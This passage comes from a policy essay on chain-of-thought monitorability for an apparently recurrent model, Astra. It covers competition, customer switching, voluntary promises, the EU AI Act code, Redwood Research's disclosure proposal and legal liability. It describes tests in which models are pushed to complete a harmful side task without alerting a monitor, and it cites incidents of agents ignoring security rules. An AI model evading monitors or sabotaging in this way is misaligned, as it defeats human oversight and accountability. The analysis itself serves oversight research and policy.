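However, nothing OpenAI has published shows that it adopted the technique because of a rival, or that it would have chosen differently as a monopolist. A monopolist also saves money when a model needs less computing. OpenAI said it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, which suggests it gave up some efficiency, though nobody outside the company knows how much. It also disclosed results that competitors could use against it.

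The episode is better evidence of a different pressure, the pressure to keep improving models. If Pachocki is right, monitorability fell mostly because OpenAI improved its pretraining, which every developer does. As a company makes better models, their reasoning gradually becomes hidden, even if the company never decides to drop a readable design. An agreement to ban loops would slow this down but not stop it.

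The fear of a race was reasonable even if the first reports were exaggerated. If a developer is willing to keep reasoning readable only as long as its rivals do, a false rumour that one of them has stopped can lead it to stop too. Pachocki tried to prevent this with his figure, but rivals had no evidence for it beyond his word. OpenAI's staff also disagreed publicly about what was worth protecting. Joshua Achiam called written reasoning too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop for safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that "things will break eventually" is no reason to break them early, especially without a replacement.

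### What customers can change and what they can see

Customers can usually replace a language model more easily than they can inspect it. Most models take and return text, so a company can often try a competitor's model by changing a few settings. Even GPT-Live, whose audio side is integral rather than modular, can use a backend from any provider.

US companies have used this freedom to adopt cheaper Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were choosing these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

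The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. A model that is easy to adopt can become hard to replace. A company may need only an afternoon to try a new model, but after a year it may have trained the model on its own data, rewritten hundreds of prompts to suit it and built tests around its usual mistakes. It would have to repeat that work with any replacement. The chairs wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, so they had a reason to emphasise the difficulty.

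An older survey also suggests that companies switch less often than they could. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 11% of companies had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, so the low figure doesn't prove that switching costs are high. A credible threat to leave can also keep prices down without anyone leaving, as in Farrell and Gallini's account of second sources.

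There is much less evidence that customers pay for inspectability. Customers' reasons in the House report were price, quality and customisation. A company that runs an open-weight model can read everything the model writes, including its full chain of thought, but this access is a side effect of a purchase it made for other reasons. Buyers of OpenAI's models generally see a summary of the reasoning instead. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. AISI warned that gaps like this could undermine its own monitoring.

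Some customers do want visible steps. OpenAI still recommends a cascade to outside developers who need to approve a reply before a customer hears it. These developers accept the delay because they want control over one step, which they can check against their own policies. Reading a chain of thought for signs of sabotage, however, mostly protects people other than the buyer, and a buyer that receives only summaries cannot tell how good the original record is. A monopolist or a generous supplier may provide such monitoring anyway, as OpenAI does for Astra, but customers' payments do not yet seem to be the reason.

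A large buyer could change this, as the US Air Force did when it required and funded an open standard for a missile. A bank or government department could contractually require its AI suppliers to provide access to full reasoning records or achieve a minimum score on a monitorability test.

### Promises without a number

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Korbak's co-authors included Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they made the recommendation as individuals, and it did not commit their employers.

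OpenAI made a firmer statement in Astra's system card, saying that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that the model's good behaviour extends to new situations. Gizmodo pointed out in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* that the company did not explain how it might define the limit. The exception is also broad, since OpenAI would decide for itself whether its new evidence was good enough.

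A promise that outsiders could test would need a numerical threshold and a consequence for missing it. OpenAI could, for example, promise not to release a model whose average score on its published monitorability tests is below 0.7 at a stated length of reasoning. A developer may hesitate to promise this because the tests are imperfect and a rival might make no such promise, which is a reason for developers to commit jointly. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, said he would love the leading labs to agree never to train a large model with unmonitorable recurrence, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to set up an industry standard. Neither proposal has become a binding agreement between the companies.

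Pachocki has called on governments to turn the companies' voluntary safety policies into mandatory standards, with auditors, public agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

### What European law requires

The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, describing its architecture, capabilities, risks and safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns the researchers' 2025 request for reports on monitorability into a report that signatories must send to a specific office.

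Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they obey the Act. OpenAI has signed. The Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the code sets no minimum level of monitorability. A developer could report that its new model is much harder to monitor than the last one and still comply, if it can justify its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The full report goes to the regulator, not the public. The regulator can use it to ask questions, but developers learn little about whether their competitors have kept reasoning readable. In the models of repeated competition, restraint depends on developers having that information.

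### Redwood's plan for disclosure

A week after Astra's release, the safety organisation Redwood Research suggested a way to provide such information. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to do three things:

- report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, with outside verification
- share their evidence about monitorability, and let independent experts see the unredacted results and run tests of their own, perhaps every six months
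- publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when they choose an architecture.

The proposal covers internal models as well as products, partly because a company can abandon a prototype more cheaply than a finished model that customers depend on. It would include any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier.

A company can have its statements verified without handing over the design. Redwood suggests that auditors could interview employees and give them a safe way to report false statements. Companies could also express depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, measured by the same method. This comparison would have made Pachocki's statement much more useful, since anyone can calculate the depth of an open model.

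Estimates of how many operations a model performs in sequence depend heavily on how the operations are counted. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, one researcher estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 for each word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who count smaller operations, get an upper bound in the thousands even for the smallest Gemma 3 model. The first researcher proposed treating a model as mainly text-based if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without writing text. By his count, GPT-3 could loop 250 times per word and still meet that standard. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that limits on depth help only if they are very low, because even a fairly shallow network can compute a lot.

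Redwood therefore asks for direct tests too. Experts would first tell a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, then try better prompts, and finally train it to avoid detection. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth is easier to define than monitorability, which measures differently depending on which tasks researchers choose and how hard they push the model.

Redwood also proposes comparing a model's progress with and without written reasoning. Suppose earlier models gained 5 points on tests without a chain of thought for every 10 points they gained overall. If a new architecture gains 12 points without a chain of thought and 10 overall, it is moving reasoning out of the written text unusually quickly. Some of the necessary data is already public, as draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have released their pretrained models' perplexity scores.

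The strongest argument against disclosure is that it can spread the techniques it is meant to control. Achiam warned after the leak that publishing technical methods helps other developers catch up. A depth figure reveals less than a description of the architecture, but rivals who saw a leading company's figure rise suddenly would still learn that greater depth was worth trying. Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it. The plan is only a proposal, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

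### Why courts need readable records

Liability already applies to AI developers in many situations, but it works only if someone can establish what went wrong. *Suspicious Minds*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (Lawfare, November 2026), argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that progress in capabilities must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI. It opens with the Hugging Face attack and a series of similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

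To see the effect on incentives, suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers. If its chain of thought shows that it chose to ignore a security rule, and records from testing show the same behaviour, the victim can argue that the developer should have foreseen the attack. If the agent left no record of its reasoning, the developer can call the break-in an unpredictable accident, and the victim may be unable to prove otherwise.

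An unreadable design could therefore reduce the liability that is supposed to discourage it. In the two-firm game, firms keep the checkable design only if the expected liability is above 4. If unreadable reasoning halves the victims' chance of winning in court, an expected liability of 5 falls to 2.5 and both firms drop the design. Courts or legislators could prevent this by presuming a developer was at fault if it failed to keep usable records. The developer would then have to prove it had taken enough care, and readable reasoning would become part of its defence.
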